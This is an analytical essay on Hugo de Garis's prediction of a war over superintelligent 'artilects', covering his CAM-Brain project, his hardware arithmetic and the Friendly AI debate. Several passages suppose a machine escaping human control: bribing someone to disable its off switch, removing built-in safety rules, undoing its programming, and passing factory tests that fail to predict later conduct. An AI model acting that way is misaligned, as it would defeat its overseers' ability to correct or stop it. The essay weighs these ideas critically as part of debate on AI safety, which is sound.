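# Critiques and reception of Hugo de Garis's artilect war thesis

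## De Garis's argument and its five premises

Hugo de Garis (born 1947) is a retired Australian researcher in artificial intelligence. He trained in mathematics and theoretical physics, earned a doctorate in Brussels, and spent most of the 1990s at a laboratory in Kyoto working on CAM-Brain, a project to evolve an artificial brain in special hardware. He later worked in Belgium, the United States and China. Outside his field, people know him mainly for predicting that humanity will fight a world war late in the 21st century over whether to build machines vastly more intelligent than any human, and that the war will kill billions of people.

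The prediction took about a decade to reach that form. In the AI Magazine article *What If AI Succeeds?*, de Garis (1989) expected the politics of the next century to center on which species would dominate the planet, and called for a world conference on the question. *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), which he wrote the same year for a philosophy journal, already described two hostile camps and a conflict on a "planetary and military scale", but gave no death toll. *Wired* interviewed him in August 1997. In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, a mailing-list post of the same day, Hal Finney (1997) found his picture of the future somewhat similar to that of the roboticist Hans Moravec. By 1999 the prediction included billions of deaths, and a post titled *Artilects & stuff* quotes de Garis calling such a war "almost inevitable" before the century ends.

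Three longer works followed, all titled *The Artilect War*. The first (2001) is a book-length draft that de Garis released while still revising it. The published book came out in 2005, and a paper for a March 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence in Memphis condenses the case into a few pages.

De Garis uses his own vocabulary. An artilect, from "artificial intellect", is a machine with mental capacities far above the human level, usually put at trillions of trillions of times, though he also uses the word loosely for the cleverer household robots that he expects to come first. Cosmists want humanity to build artilects, Terrans want humanity never to build them, and Cyborgs want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their own brains. In the 1990 essay, de Garis calls the Terrans "Terras" and does not include Cyborgs. In the 2001 draft, he admits that he chose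 the labels to favour the Cosmists, whose name suggests the cosmos, while their opponents' name suggests only the earth.

De Garis does not number his steps, but the argument comes apart into five premises:

1. Capability. The technology of this century will allow people to build artilects.
2. Unpredictability. Engineers will have to evolve artilects instead of designing them, so nobody will be able to guarantee how artilects will behave towards people.
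3. Division. Humanity will split over whether to build them, into camps that cannot compromise.
4. War. The Terrans must strike before artilects exist, and the Cosmists, who can see this coming, will be ready.
5. Death toll. A major war with late 21st-century weapons will kill billions.

### Why artilects are possible, and why nobody could vouch for them

De Garis bases the capability premise partly on trends in computer hardware and partly on neuroscience. He concedes that speed and memory may not be enough to make a machine intelligent. Some colleagues had accused him of assuming that they were, and he says he is open to the physicist Roger Penrose's view that a conscious machine would need something more than computation. He answers that people are proof that matter can be arranged to be intelligent and conscious. A fertilised egg turns molecules from the mother's food into such a creature,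 and science can copy nature's method until it succeeds. He expects neuroscientists to use molecular-scale robots to learn how brain circuits work, and brain builders to put each finding into their machines as it arrives.

De Garis expects this piecemeal progress to be slow, and the rest of his argument depends on it. He uses the term "climbing time" for the years between the first signs of real intelligence in machines and the explosive growth that many of his colleagues call the singularity. If the climbing time lasted less than about five years, the public would not have time to divide into camps and there would be no war among humans, though humans and artilects might still fight each other. He thinks it will begin no earlier than 2030 and last at least ten years, probably much longer.

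The premise of unpredictability comes from de Garis's own working method, evolutionary engineering. In his doctoral research, he encoded the connection strengths of a small neural network as a string of 2,048 ones and zeros and let the network control a pair of simulated stick legs. He started with a population of random strings, kept those whose legs walked furthest, copied them with a few random changes and some swapping of parts, discarded the worst, and repeated the cycle hundreds of times. The engineer measures only the distance walked and doesn't need to understand why a network succeeds. De Garis regards this as the method's great strength, since it can produce systems more complex than any engineer could plan. He sees no other practical way to build something on the scale of the human brain, which has about a quadrillion connections.

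The drawback is that the builder cannot predict future behaviour from the structure. With enough patience, one might take an evolved circuit apart and explain what it did. Predicting what a brain assembled from a great many such circuits will do next is harder, and de Garis thinks it is impossible in principle for an artilect.

De Garis thinks the risk grows once artilects begin to experiment on themselves. In the 1990 essay he points out that any machine must have some topmost structures that nothing above them evaluates, so it is unclear by what standard the machine would judge a change to them. Living things are tested only by survival, and he suspects that artilects may end up with the same test. Any sympathy for people that their makers had built in could then disappear as the artilects tried to improve themselves. He therefore dismisses the Three Laws of Robotics, the rules in Isaac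 Asimov's fiction that stop robots from harming people, because mutation would change the circuits that held the rules and a clever enough machine could remove them. He is almost as doubtful about an off switch. It might work on an isolated machine, but switching off a network on which the world economy depended could do more damage than people were willing to accept. A machine that knew about its switch could also bribe someone to disable it, perhaps with a cure for cancer.

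De Garis argues that no one can rule out hostile artilects in advance, but he does not predict that they will be hostile. He allows that they may ignore people altogether or leave the planet in search of something more interesting.

### The three camps

De Garis gives the Cosmists six arguments and finds the "big picture" argument the strongest. A human lives about 80 years in a universe billions of years old and will never see or understand much of it, but an immortal artilect could. Two more arguments concern religion. De Garis expects most Cosmists to reject the traditional faiths as pre-scientific but still feel the longing behind them, and he thinks building a god that the laws of physics allow would satisfy that longing. He also holds that curiosity and striving are in human genes, so people will build artilects for much the same reason that Hillary climbed Everest.

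He describes the remaining two as passive because they would operate even if no Cosmist made them. Once household robots, teaching machines and talking companions form the world's largest industry, millions of livelihoods will depend on making next year's model smarter. Military rivalry will add even stronger pressure. Neither the United States nor China could risk letting the other build the better robot soldier, so weapons laboratories would continue in greater secrecy after public pressure had slowed commercial ones.

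The Terrans' first argument is self-defence. A jury will sympathise with someone who shoots a burglar to save the rest of the family, and de Garis has the Terrans use the same reasoning to justify killing a few million Cosmists, which might save billions of people. He expects their main argument to be that the machines are unpredictable. If nobody can quantify the risk of extermination, nobody can show that it is small, and the only way to bring it to zero is never to build the machines. The Terrans also count fear as a harm, even if it is irrational, because dread of the machines in their living rooms would already be spoiling the lives of several billion people.

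Another complaint is that Cosmists gamble with other people's lives, because anyone who accepts the risk of building an artilect accepts it on behalf of everybody. The 1990 essay suggests sending the Cosmists to a distant planet to build their machines and take the consequences, but immediately adds that the artilects might come back.

The Cyborgs seem to offer a way to avoid the conflict, since humans who gradually became artilects would have no rival species to fear. De Garis calls this naive. It would work only if everyone converted at the same rate, and he is sure that millions of people, perhaps billions, would refuse. He also thinks the human part of a Cyborg would soon matter very little. By his figures, an implant the size of a grain of sugar could have trillions of times the computing power of the brain around it. He imagines a young mother who has one put into her newborn and finds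 that she has exchanged her baby for an "artilect in human disguise". He expects Terrans to treat Cyborgs as enemies on a par with artilects, and harder to spot, so the growing presence of Cyborgs would bring the war closer.

De Garis thinks the two camps cannot compromise because humanity must either let machines pass the human level or stop them. He expects most people to feel the pull of both sides, as he does, and reports that his lecture audiences divide roughly evenly, but a population with mixed feelings will still have to choose. He models the conflict on the 20th century's dispute over who should own capital, which produced the Cold War. He expects passions to run higher this time because the survival of the species is at stake.

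### The first strike

In de Garis's 2001 account, the violence begins on the fringe as machines approach human intelligence. Terran groups sabotage the companies that build them and assassinate their chiefs, while most people grudgingly tolerate the machines as long as nobody gets hurt. Then something goes wrong, such as a household robot poisoning its owners or a network of military machines slipping out of control. Public anger forces governments towards a worldwide ban on raising machine intelligence further. Countries that depend on the industry resist for a time, and the committed Cosmists go underground.

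De Garis gives the Terrans at least an even chance of defeating their present opponents, who are human, but no chance against advanced artilects. The longer the Terrans wait, the more they risk having to fight artilects, so a Terran leader who takes the danger seriously will want to kill the Cosmists and Cyborgs while that is still possible. The Cosmists can foresee this and have every reason to arm themselves in advance, so they will be able to fight back when the first attack comes.

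De Garis has described two ways the war could break out. In the 2001 draft, the Cosmists set up a secret colony on an asteroid, perhaps using a mining company as a front, and develop a weapon there to deter attack. The Terrans discover the colony's purpose, the two sides threaten each other with destruction, and deterrence fails. In the 2008 paper, he replaces this scenario with one in which the Terrans seize control of a world government in a coup and begin a global purge, and the Cosmists strike back with their own forces. He offers the asteroid story as an example and says the details matter little to him, since he thinks most scenarios would end the same way.

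In the draft, de Garis considers eight alternatives to the outcome he predicts, including a quick Terran victory with few losses, a general conversion to Cyborg life, and a successful Cosmist escape into deep space. He takes two of them somewhat seriously. He calls it plausible that people would get used to artilects, which would then depart in peace, and he says that the escape into space "might just be the one that happens". He ultimately rejects the peaceful departure because he thinks no responsible Terran leader would risk the species on it. He rejects the escape because he expects the Terrans, with billions of brains to draw on, to eventually build something fast enough to catch the Cosmists. He asks readers with a better idea to contact him, which he says would help him sleep.

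The last premise is that the war would kill billions of people, a scale for which de Garis coined the word "gigadeath". He gets this figure by extending the rising death tolls of major wars since Napoleon to the end of this century. The weapons he has in mind include engineered plagues that attack the brain and tiny self-copying machines that eat all the plants.

### A Cosmist who warns against Cosmism

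De Garis spent his career working on early versions of the machines he thinks people will kill each other over, and he openly sides with those who want to build them. He asks readers to imagine a visitor who came to Earth three billion years ago, when all life was bacterial, and altered the bacteria so that nothing more complex could ever evolve from them. There would have been no plants, no animals and no Beethoven. He supposes most people would think that a tragedy, even though the rise of larger creatures was hard on the bacteria. He sees refusing to build artilects as the same act, with humans in place of the bacteria.

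He sums up his position as "publicly I'm Terran" and "privately I'm Cosmist". He takes the public stance because he believes researchers see what is coming decades before anyone else and so have a duty to warn the public. The warning should come early enough for people to choose what to do, including whether to stop researchers like him. He grants that it might hasten the war, but he thinks humanity is more likely to survive a war among humans than an attempt by artilects to exterminate it. He considers it too early to stop his own research because he expects decades of useful and harmless robots first, and he doubts that others would stop if he did.

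The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in his essay *Hugo de Garis*, called de Garis "a seething, bubbling mass of contradictions". De Garis hardly disputes this. He asked himself whether he would go on if he knew for certain that billions would die. His "cold Cosmist side" would push ahead, but the rest of him finds the idea repulsive, and he concludes that he will have to live with the dilemma.

### Which criticism meets which premise

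The charge of hypocrisy is about de Garis himself and doesn't affect any of the five premises. Doubts about his brain-building record and his timetable concern the capability premise. They can also apply to the unpredictability premise, because it assumes that artilects will be built by evolutionary engineering, and a different method might give their builders more control. Advocates of Friendly AI, meaning AI designed to have and keep goals that are good for humans, dispute the unpredictability premise directly. If someone could guarantee an artilect's conduct, the Terrans would lose their main reason to fight.

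Those who expect people and machines to merge peacefully reject the premise of division. Anyone who expects machine intelligence to take off within a few years would dispute the premises of both division and war, since the camps would never have time to form. Critics who accuse de Garis of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and leaves societies little choice, object to the same two premises, where he moves from what people might do to what they will do. The complaint of sensationalism applies most directly to the death toll.

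## Brain-building claims and timelines

Like many others, de Garis forecast superhuman machines, but he also tried to build a distant precursor to one on a schedule he announced in advance. In 1993, at the ATR laboratory in Kyoto, he set the CAM-Brain project the goal of building an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. The project's results are a starting point for anyone who doubts the capability premise.

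### How the CAM-Brain Machine worked

CAM stands for "cellular automata machine". A cellular automaton is a grid of cells in which each cell updates its state at each clock tick, following a fixed rule based only on its own state and those of its neighbours. De Garis wanted to grow neural networks inside such a grid because inexpensive computer memory could hold a great many cells and special hardware could update them very fast. The American company Genobyte built that hardware, the CAM-Brain Machine (CBM), which used 72 reprogrammable chips.

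*ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains* (de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara, 2000), written in December 1998, describes how the machine would produce one small network, called a module. The machine starts with a cube of 24 × 24 × 24 blank cells and turns some at random into neurons. Each neuron sends growth signals into the blank cells around it, which become either axons, carrying signals away from the neuron, or dendrites, bringing signals in. Every cell holds a six-bit instruction for any growth signal that arrives, such as "grow straight", "turn left" or "split". These instructions and some data about the neurons make up a "chromosome" of about 91,000 bits.

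Once the network has grown, the machine feeds pulses into it and compares the pulses that come out with a target the engineer has written down. A module is fitter if the total difference is smaller. The system then breeds from the best modules, much as de Garis had bred his stick legs that walked. A full run takes a population of 30 to 100 modules through 200 to 600 generations and may involve 60,000 tests. The group's previous computer, built at MIT, took up to 69 minutes to do this, while the CBM took about a second.

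The method produced working circuits, at least in the software simulations the group ran before the machine arrived. One module computed the "exclusive or" of two inputs and scored 240 out of 256 after about 20 generations. Another detected motion, as certain cells in a cat's visual system do. Over 90 clock ticks, it fired 35 more pulses when a line moved across its input grid than when the same number of points lit up at random. De Garis and his co-authors say they have "no idea" how this circuit works, and call the trade-off "superior engineering, but inferior science".

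They define an artificial brain as an assembly of tens of thousands of such modules. A human architect, not evolution, decided what each module should do and which other modules it should feed. The machine then ran the modules one after another, storing each one's output as input for the others, and cycled through all of them enough times per second to steer a robot.

This division of labour was a serious weakness. De Garis favoured evolution because it spares engineers from having to understand the product, but they still had to know how to split a mind into 32,000 jobs and write a target for each. De Garis and colleagues called designing the first such brain the project's greatest research challenge. They estimated that each module would take half an hour of human thought and a second of machine time, so four engineers would need two years to specify a full brain. A brain of a billion neurons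 would have needed almost 900,000 modules and, at the same rate, roughly a hundred engineers.

### From a billion neurons to 75 million

De Garis continued to describe the schedule as sound while it slipped. In *"CAM-Brain" ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (1996), he wrote that brain building "should become concrete within a year or two", but added that a billion neurons would probably require a machine made of nanoscale electronics, which did not exist. The following year, according to the abstract *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, he told a seminar at George Mason University that his group had made circuits with 10 million neurons and would reach the target on time. A December 1997 mailing-list post, *the latest on de Garis's CAM brains*, quotes his plan to have the CBM finished by the summer of 1998.

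Genobyte finished the CAM-Brain Machine in March 1999, with room for about 40 million neurons. In its report, the group insisted that the promised billion was "still reachable if we really want". The last figure, in De Garis and Korkin's *The CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)* (2002), was 75 million, or 7.5 per cent of the promise. Even this is generous to the project, because it counts the neurons that the machine could hold and update. The earlier figure of 40 million came from multiplying 32,768 modules by 1,152 neurons each, and the group published it before evolving the modules.

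The brain was supposed to control a robot kitten called Robokoneko. The group said it chose a kitten to attract media attention, which it hoped would bring funding after 2001, and designed a body about 25 centimetres long with 23 motors. It did not want to pay for the body until simulations had shown that evolved modules could move it. Those simulations ran on an ordinary PC, which was far too slow for tens of thousands of tests, so the group simplified the kitten to a set of blocks and wrote approximate starting values by hand. The simulations could not benefit from the CBM's speed, a compromise de Garis and his co-authors called "a necessary evil".

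By March 1999 the block kitten could walk, veer left, bow, stretch and do a sort of breaststroke. About two years later it still existed only on a screen. *Genobyte's Brain thinks for itself*, a short profile of the company, describes its founder, Michael Korkin, showing a virtual cat that walked, jumped and pranced after several thousand generations of evolution. Korkin explained that the "chromosome" was the sequence of motor actions. Taken literally, this means evolution had shaped a routine for the cat to perform rather than a brain that decides what to do.

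The money then ran out. ATR closed the laboratory in February 2001. De Garis had already moved to Starlab, a private research institute in Brussels, which paid his salary but, as Goertzel reports in *Hugo de Garis*, did not adequately support the brain-building. Starlab went bankrupt the same year. Genobyte had built four of the machines, at about $400,000 each, and could build only a few more to the same design because the manufacturer had stopped making one of the chips.

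In a 2008 conference paper, de Garis announced another attempt, the four-year China-Brain project. Its budget was 3 million yuan, roughly the price of one CAM-Brain Machine (CBM). The project aimed to build a brain of 15,000 evolved modules, fewer than half as many as the CBM could hold. De Garis retired in late 2010, before the four years were up.

### What outsiders made of the machine

Independent technical assessments are scarce, and the two most useful are favorable. In *Building Artificial Brains*, a paper for a course called "AI Hope and Hype" taught by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, Sean McLennan (1999) judged the CBM "a monumental achievement" that would be valuable even if the kitten failed. McLennan was writing in the month the machine was finished and relied heavily on the group's own papers, so he was judging the design more than its results. He also noticed that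 the networks did not learn, so experience could not improve a module once it had evolved. This limitation looks more serious now than it did then. De Garis and his co-authors hoped to get around it with modules whose signals kept circulating after the input stopped, as a kind of memory, but in their report this was still an idea for future work.

Goertzel was just as impressed. He called the CBM "a huge boon to AI research" and thought that one maverick getting such hardware built showed how little imagination mainstream researchers had. His main technical objection was that the user must specify the exact output the network should give for each input. This is easy for a line detector, but an engineer can't write down in advance the correct outputs for learning to deal with other people. Goertzel expected the machine to need substantial changes before it could serve a complete AI system.

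The group's own report supports him, since the group promised results only if "the desired input/output function is known". For the kitten, nobody could write down the right pulses for a good walk, so the group had to judge the walk itself in a simulator, which slowed the work to the simulator's pace. Language models qualify the objection slightly. Developers train them to predict the next piece of a text, so these networks also get a right answer for every input, but the text itself supplies the answers and no engineer has to spend half an hour on each.

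### The hardware arithmetic

CAM-Brain's failure does not settle whether anyone could build an artilect. De Garis rests that claim on a calculation of how fast matter can process information. He takes a brain of 10¹¹ neurons, gives each neuron 10⁴ connections (synapses), and assumes that each connection signals at no more than 10 bits per second:

10¹¹ × 10⁴ × 10 = 10¹⁶ bits per second.

For the artilect, he extends Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two, until a single atom stores one bit, which he expected by about 2020. A hand-held object would then hold about 10²⁴ bits, and if each atom could switch in a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), the object could switch 10³⁹ bits per second. De Garis writes "roughly" 10⁴⁰, ten times what his figures give, but the difference hardly matters here. Dividing 10⁴⁰ by 10¹⁶ gives 10²⁴, the "trillions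 of trillions" by which he says artilects will surpass people.

His figure for the brain was a common one. Even the science writer John Horgan, who considers the singularity a religious idea, used it in *The Singularity*, a 2008 special report by the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. In Horgan's article, the neurobiologist Steven Rose objected that brains also compute through genetic and hormonal processes, so their true power may be many orders of magnitude greater. But even if brains were a million times as powerful as the estimate, a machine running at 10⁴⁰ would still be 10¹⁸ times as fast.

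Heat is the harder problem. Ordinary computing is irreversible, meaning that many of its operations discard information and nobody could work backwards from the output to the input. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, that comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If each of the artilect's operations erased one bit, its power consumption would be at least

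10⁴⁰ × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁹ watts.

That is more than 150 times the power of all the sunlight reaching the Earth, and it would have to escape from something the size of a hand. De Garis says such circuits would explode, so he relies on reversible computing, in which every operation preserves enough information to run it backwards. Because no information is erased, Landauer's minimum does not apply.

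De Garis goes too far in saying that reversible computing "does not generate heat", which is true only of an ideal device. Real devices waste some energy, generally more the faster they run, and his atoms have to switch every femtosecond. To perform 10⁴⁰ operations per second on 100 watts, a machine could lose at most 10⁻³⁸ joules per operation, which is a few billionths of a billionth of Landauer's minimum and far below what any known technology achieves.

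The date was wrong too. Nobody had a hand-held memory of a trillion trillion bits in 2020, and nobody has one now. In *Singular Simplicity*, another article in the magazine's special report, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) complained that believers reach the singularity by working exponential growth "through to its logical conclusion". The complaint fits this part of de Garis's argument well. But the capability premise needs far less than 10⁴⁰. A machine that reasoned a thousand times better than any person would be enough to frighten the Terrans, and the laws of physics allow computers much faster than today's.

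A faster computer does not necessarily reason better. The psychologist Steven Pinker told IEEE Spectrum that processing power "is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". De Garis partly concedes the point, writing in 2008 that the best supercomputers were close to 10¹⁶ bits per second and yet "far from being intelligent by human standards". In the same paper, though, he announces a proof that artilects will outdo people mentally by a factor of 10²⁴. The proof consists of the multiplication above, followed by the condition "If the artilect can be made intelligent".

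Supercomputers passed 10¹⁶ operations per second in 2011 without becoming intelligent, so Pinker was right that speed is not enough. But speed was still necessary, since the AI systems of the 2020s improved largely because their developers used far more computing power to train them.

### Timelines, judged from 2026

In 1997, Finney had little to judge from except de Garis's interview and his plan for a brain of a million neurons. He remarked that de Garis had "a ways to go before his machines take over", which is still true of de Garis's own machines.

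De Garis would have mostly agreed. Around 2001, he told Goertzel that "real AI" was "still many decades away". He said nobody knew what an idea was or how the brain stored a memory. To find out, researchers would have to wait a decade or two for technology that could scan a brain in enough detail, then analyse the results with molecular-scale circuits. This long-range forecast was quite cautious, unlike his wildly optimistic near-term promises for CAM-Brain.

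The experts whom IEEE Spectrum consulted in 2008 were mostly even more cautious. Hofstadter doubted that the singularity would come "in the next couple of centuries". Pinker saw "not the slightest reason" to believe in it. Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, thought it unlikely to happen for a long time, but said he didn't know why he felt that way. Jeff Hawkins, who founded a company to build software modelled on the brain's cortex, ruled out any runaway growth of machine intelligence but thought machines more intelligent than humans might come quickly. The roboticist Rodney Brooks strongly suspected that human-like AI would not arrive before 2030. He listed four things it would need, including the object recognition of a two-year-old and the language of a four-year-old, and said they might take 10 years or 100.

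*The Singularity, AI and IEEE* (2008), a blog post about the special report, argues that evolution has compressed an enormous amount of information into the structure of the brain, and that AI would somehow have to repeat that work. The prospects looked poor, based on a crude estimate of the computing power nature had used. Its author did not expect to live to see a machine pass a strong version of the Turing test, in which a computer must pass for human in conversation. The argument counts particularly against de Garis because he proposed to repeat evolution's work more or less directly, one module at a time.

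As of late 2026, AI systems hold fluent conversations, often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. In the 2008 report, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi proposed testing a machine for consciousness by asking it to describe a picture concisely, and observed that no program came close. Less than two decades later, programs do this routinely, though that does not settle whether they are conscious.

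Developers achieved this by training one very large network, not by evolving modules or scanning brains. They calculate which small change to each connection would reduce the network's errors, then make all those changes together, whereas evolutionary search tries changes blindly and keeps the ones that help. Developers could also train on text and pictures made by people, which already contain much of what evolution and culture took so long to produce. The argument from evolution did not account for this shortcut. De Garis was right to bet on large neural networks in fast hardware and to expect that their makers would not fully understand them, but he was wrong about how to make them and what had to be discovered first.

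A similar qualification applies to the sceptics. The magazine had asked them about the singularity, which several took to mean runaway growth in machine intelligence, and they may yet be right about that. Brooks's date has not arrived either. But capable AI came much sooner than Hofstadter, Pinker or Moore had led readers to expect, and Hofstadter has since revised his opinion, according to the title of the online post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*.

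The capability premise is therefore more plausible now than when de Garis argued for it, almost entirely because of other people's work. No one has built an artilect in his sense, and his figure of 10⁴⁰ remains a fantasy, but the century has more than seventy years left. The early arrival of capable AI is awkward for the rest of his argument. He expected real AI to take decades and machines to grow smarter year by year, which would give his two camps time to form and arm themselves, but they may now have less time than he assumed.

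## The Friendly AI objection and de Garis's reply

In June 2000 a subscriber to a mailing list announced that the Discovery Channel would soon show a documentary about the war de Garis predicted, and joked that it was all Bill Joy's fault. Joy, a computer scientist, had published an essay that spring urging humanity to give up some dangerous lines of research, including work on intelligent robots. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute that year at the age of 20, replied that de Garis had started long before Joy. He added that there was "no visible sign" that either man really cared about preventing the holocausts he foresaw (Yudkowsky, 2000).

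Most of the message is about showmanship, but this remark points to the most direct objection to the unpredictability premise. De Garis says humanity can either build artilects and risk extermination or ban them and risk a war. If engineers could give artilects lasting goals that were good for people, this would be a false choice. De Garis would then have spent years publicising a dilemma without working on the one problem whose solution would remove it.

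Yudkowsky was himself a Cosmist at the time, in de Garis's vocabulary. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of the same name, recalls that Yudkowsky was more excited than frightened and hoped to solve the problem himself before anyone else built an unsafe machine. Goertzel quotes a 1996 essay in which Yudkowsky calculated that the singularity would arrive in 2021 and added that he would "like to do it sooner".

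### What Friendly AI proposed

Yudkowsky set out his solution in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a book-length document from the Singularity Institute. He argued that natural selection made people selfish and hungry for power, and that a machine designed from scratch need not share these traits. He therefore saw little point in restraining a hostile machine with rules like Asimov's. He proposed that designers make friendliness the machine's highest goal and derive all its other goals from it, so that it would pursue money or knowledge only as a means to being friendly.

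He did not expect programmers to describe friendliness correctly on the first attempt. The machine was supposed to treat their description as an approximation of what they meant, and their later corrections as evidence of that meaning.

The plan also needs the goals to survive when the machine rewrites itself, and here it relies on a simple argument. Suppose U is the measure by which the machine now judges outcomes. It has a reason to change its goals only if

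E[U | change] > E[U | no change],

where E stands for the result it expects on average. A future self that still pursues U will normally achieve more of U than one that pursues something else, so the machine will normally refuse the change. Parents who love their children would refuse a pill that made them stop caring, even if they knew they would feel fine afterwards.

This answers de Garis's 1990 puzzle about how a machine could judge a change to its topmost structures. The machine can judge the change by its existing goals and need not fall back on survival.

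### What de Garis had to say about it

De Garis was answering cruder versions of the Friendly AI idea by 2001, although a common complaint is that he never engaged with it. In his draft book, he prints a letter from a reader who wants to put "respect for humanity" into the basic start-up software of early artilects, which would then copy it into their successors. De Garis rejects this for the same reason he rejects Asimov's laws, which is that mutation could change the circuits. Another reader suggests not giving the machines access to weapons, but de Garis thinks a clever machine could get them through bribery. Cutting the machine off from the world might help, but he sees no reason to build one that is cut off.

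He took on the Singularity Institute by name in August 2012, in an essay for H+ Magazine, a transhumanist publication. (Transhumanists want to use technology to extend human abilities.) 33rd Square's *Hugo De Garis Falls Out With The Transhumanists* (2012), a blog post, summarises his five arguments:

- People cannot bind the motives of a mind trillions of trillions of times above their own.
- The only way to learn how a brain-like network behaves is to run it, and by then it may be too late.
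- Politicians will ban artilects whatever the Institute promises.
- Cosmic rays will mutate the molecular circuits of a machine that started out friendly.
- Builders will have to use evolutionary engineering, which makes the result unpredictable.

The blogger found much of this persuasive and disputed only the point about politicians at length. The replies below without a critic's name are reconstructions based on the Friendly AI position and ordinary engineering, not answers anyone gave de Garis.

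### Choosing the goals of a superior mind

De Garis calls the hope that a machine would stay friendly however much it changed itself "naïve and intellectually contemptible". The worry behind the insult is reasonable. The designers have to write down a goal in their own concepts, and the machine may outgrow them. If it learned to describe the world without concepts like "person" or "happy", it would have to translate an instruction to keep people happy into its own concepts, and the designers could not check the translation.

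In *Humanity Won't Be Augmented, It Will Be Drowned*, a section of the same essay, de Garis (2012) claims that a cubic millimetre of sand could out-compute a human brain by a factor of a quintillion (10¹⁸). His usual assumptions of one bit per atom and one femtosecond per switch give a somewhat higher factor, about 8 × 10¹⁸. That much quartz contains about 8 × 10¹⁹ atoms, which could make 8 × 10³⁴ switches per second, compared with his figure of 10¹⁶ for the brain.

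But an artilect's speed advantage does not determine its goals. Under the Friendly AI proposal, people choose those goals while the artilect is still weaker than they are, so they do not have to outwit a finished one. As its intelligence grows, it becomes better able to protect the goals it was given. De Garis remarks in the 2001 draft that artilects could "simply undo the human programming if they choose to", but they would need a motive to do so, and he does not supply one.

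This reply answers the claim that friendliness could not last even in principle, but it doesn't show that anyone can achieve it. A machine would protect a badly specified goal as strongly as a good one, so the designers might have to get the goal right before the machine became too strong to correct. Yudkowsky hoped to avoid this with a machine that welcomed correction, but building one is part of the same unsolved problem. According to Goertzel, Yudkowsky became increasingly impressed over the years by how hard it was to define "friendly" and to keep a machine friendly as it outgrew human understanding.

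The argument also depends on the machine having a definite measure U. Goertzel contrasts this with the work of David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, who describe intelligence as an open-ended process in which a mind keeps reorganising itself along with its surroundings. Goertzel finds the future less threatening under their account. Yet such a mind would have no fixed goal to defend, so its designers could not rely on it to keep the goal they gave it. De Garis's artilects, which experiment on their own brains, are closer to this kind of mind than to the kind Yudkowsky describes.

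### Networks that nobody can read

The arguments from complexity and from evolutionary engineering are closely related. De Garis values evolution because it selects circuits by their score alone, but this is a serious defect for safety. Two circuits with the same score may behave quite differently in situations the test did not include, and the procedure has no way to select the safer one.

In the 2001 draft, the Cosmists propose to test artilects in the factory before selling them. The Terrans object that a machine with at least human intelligence might suddenly become far more intelligent than humans during the test. They also ask how factory testing could ensure the safety of a household robot that keeps learning after it leaves the factory.

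Part of the 2012 version is mistaken. De Garis expected artilects to abandon the conventional computer, with its "rigid input output predictability", but today's large neural networks run on ordinary digital chips. These can be made to give the same output every time, yet people still cannot work out in advance what the networks will do. Evolutionary engineering was not inevitable either, since developers train these networks by calculating corrections. A supporter of Friendly AI could add that evolved machines were never part of the plan, and that if evolution gives unpredictable results, that is a reason to build AI another way.

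Training networks instead of evolving them helps the Friendly AI case less than one might hope. Training, like evolution, adjusts a network according to what it does, and the developers do not write its goals. They can inspect every number inside the network and still not know what its goals are.

A better reply is that trust does not require full prediction. A weak chess player cannot foresee a grandmaster's moves but can safely predict that the grandmaster will try to win. Similarly, developers would not have to foresee an artilect's every action if they could establish its aims. They could practise on weaker machines first, and de Garis himself expects decades of harmless robots.

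Developers can now practise on such machines. They can test how a model behaves and study parts of its network, but good behaviour in tests does not guarantee good behaviour in untested situations or from a more capable successor.

De Garis's argument from complexity is therefore the strongest of the five, although it supports a weaker conclusion than his. Developers cannot yet verify the goals of their most advanced models, but their failure to do so in 2026 does not establish his claim that nobody ever could.

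### Cosmic rays

Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, occasionally flip bits in ordinary computer memory. If artilects store one bit per atom, much smaller disturbances could damage them. De Garis worries that a mutated artilect would acquire strange new goals and have the intelligence to pursue them.

Engineers deal with such errors through redundancy. In the simplest scheme, the machine keeps three copies of each bit and goes with the majority. If each copy has an independent chance p of being wrong, the vote fails only when at least two are wrong together:

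3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p².

For p = 10⁻⁶, that is about 3 × 10⁻¹², or one failure in about 330 billion votes. This is still far too high at de Garis's speeds, because a machine taking 10⁴⁰ votes per second would get about 3 × 10²⁸ of them wrong every second. But the failure rate drops steeply as copies are added. With 19 copies, a vote fails only if at least ten are wrong together, and the probability of that is about 9 × 10⁻⁵⁶. The same machine would then make about one mistake every 34 million years.

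The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that the copies fail independently. One particle could damage several neighbouring copies, so designers would have to keep them apart. They would also have to protect the circuit that counts the votes. Voting doesn't help if the designers wrote the wrong goal into all 19 copies. But an artilect could hardly think without correcting its errors, and whatever protects its arithmetic can also protect its goals.

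The cosmic-ray argument is the weakest of the five, and de Garis's own 2008 paper undercuts it. In that paper, he predicts that artilects will be topological quantum computers, a proposed type of machine that spreads each piece of information over a whole system so that a local disturbance cannot easily destroy it. He describes them as "robust against noise". Noise could still affect these machines, but he can't rely on this hardware to make artilects possible and then ignore it when he argues that they will go mad.

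### Would the politicians listen?

De Garis's political argument is that Terran politicians will never allow artilects, so the Singularity Institute is wasting its money. 33rd Square called this "by far the weakest" of his points and compared it to saying that nobody will ever clone a human because the law forbids it, when someone somewhere would do it anyway. Fourteen years later, nobody is known to have produced a cloned human, which weakens the comparison.

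A better answer comes from de Garis's own scenario, in which the Cosmists go underground and carry on building after governments impose a ban. A safe design would be most valuable in that case, because the ban would not make their machines safe. De Garis's conclusion that safety research is pointless depends on the ban holding, even though the war he predicts depends on people defying it.

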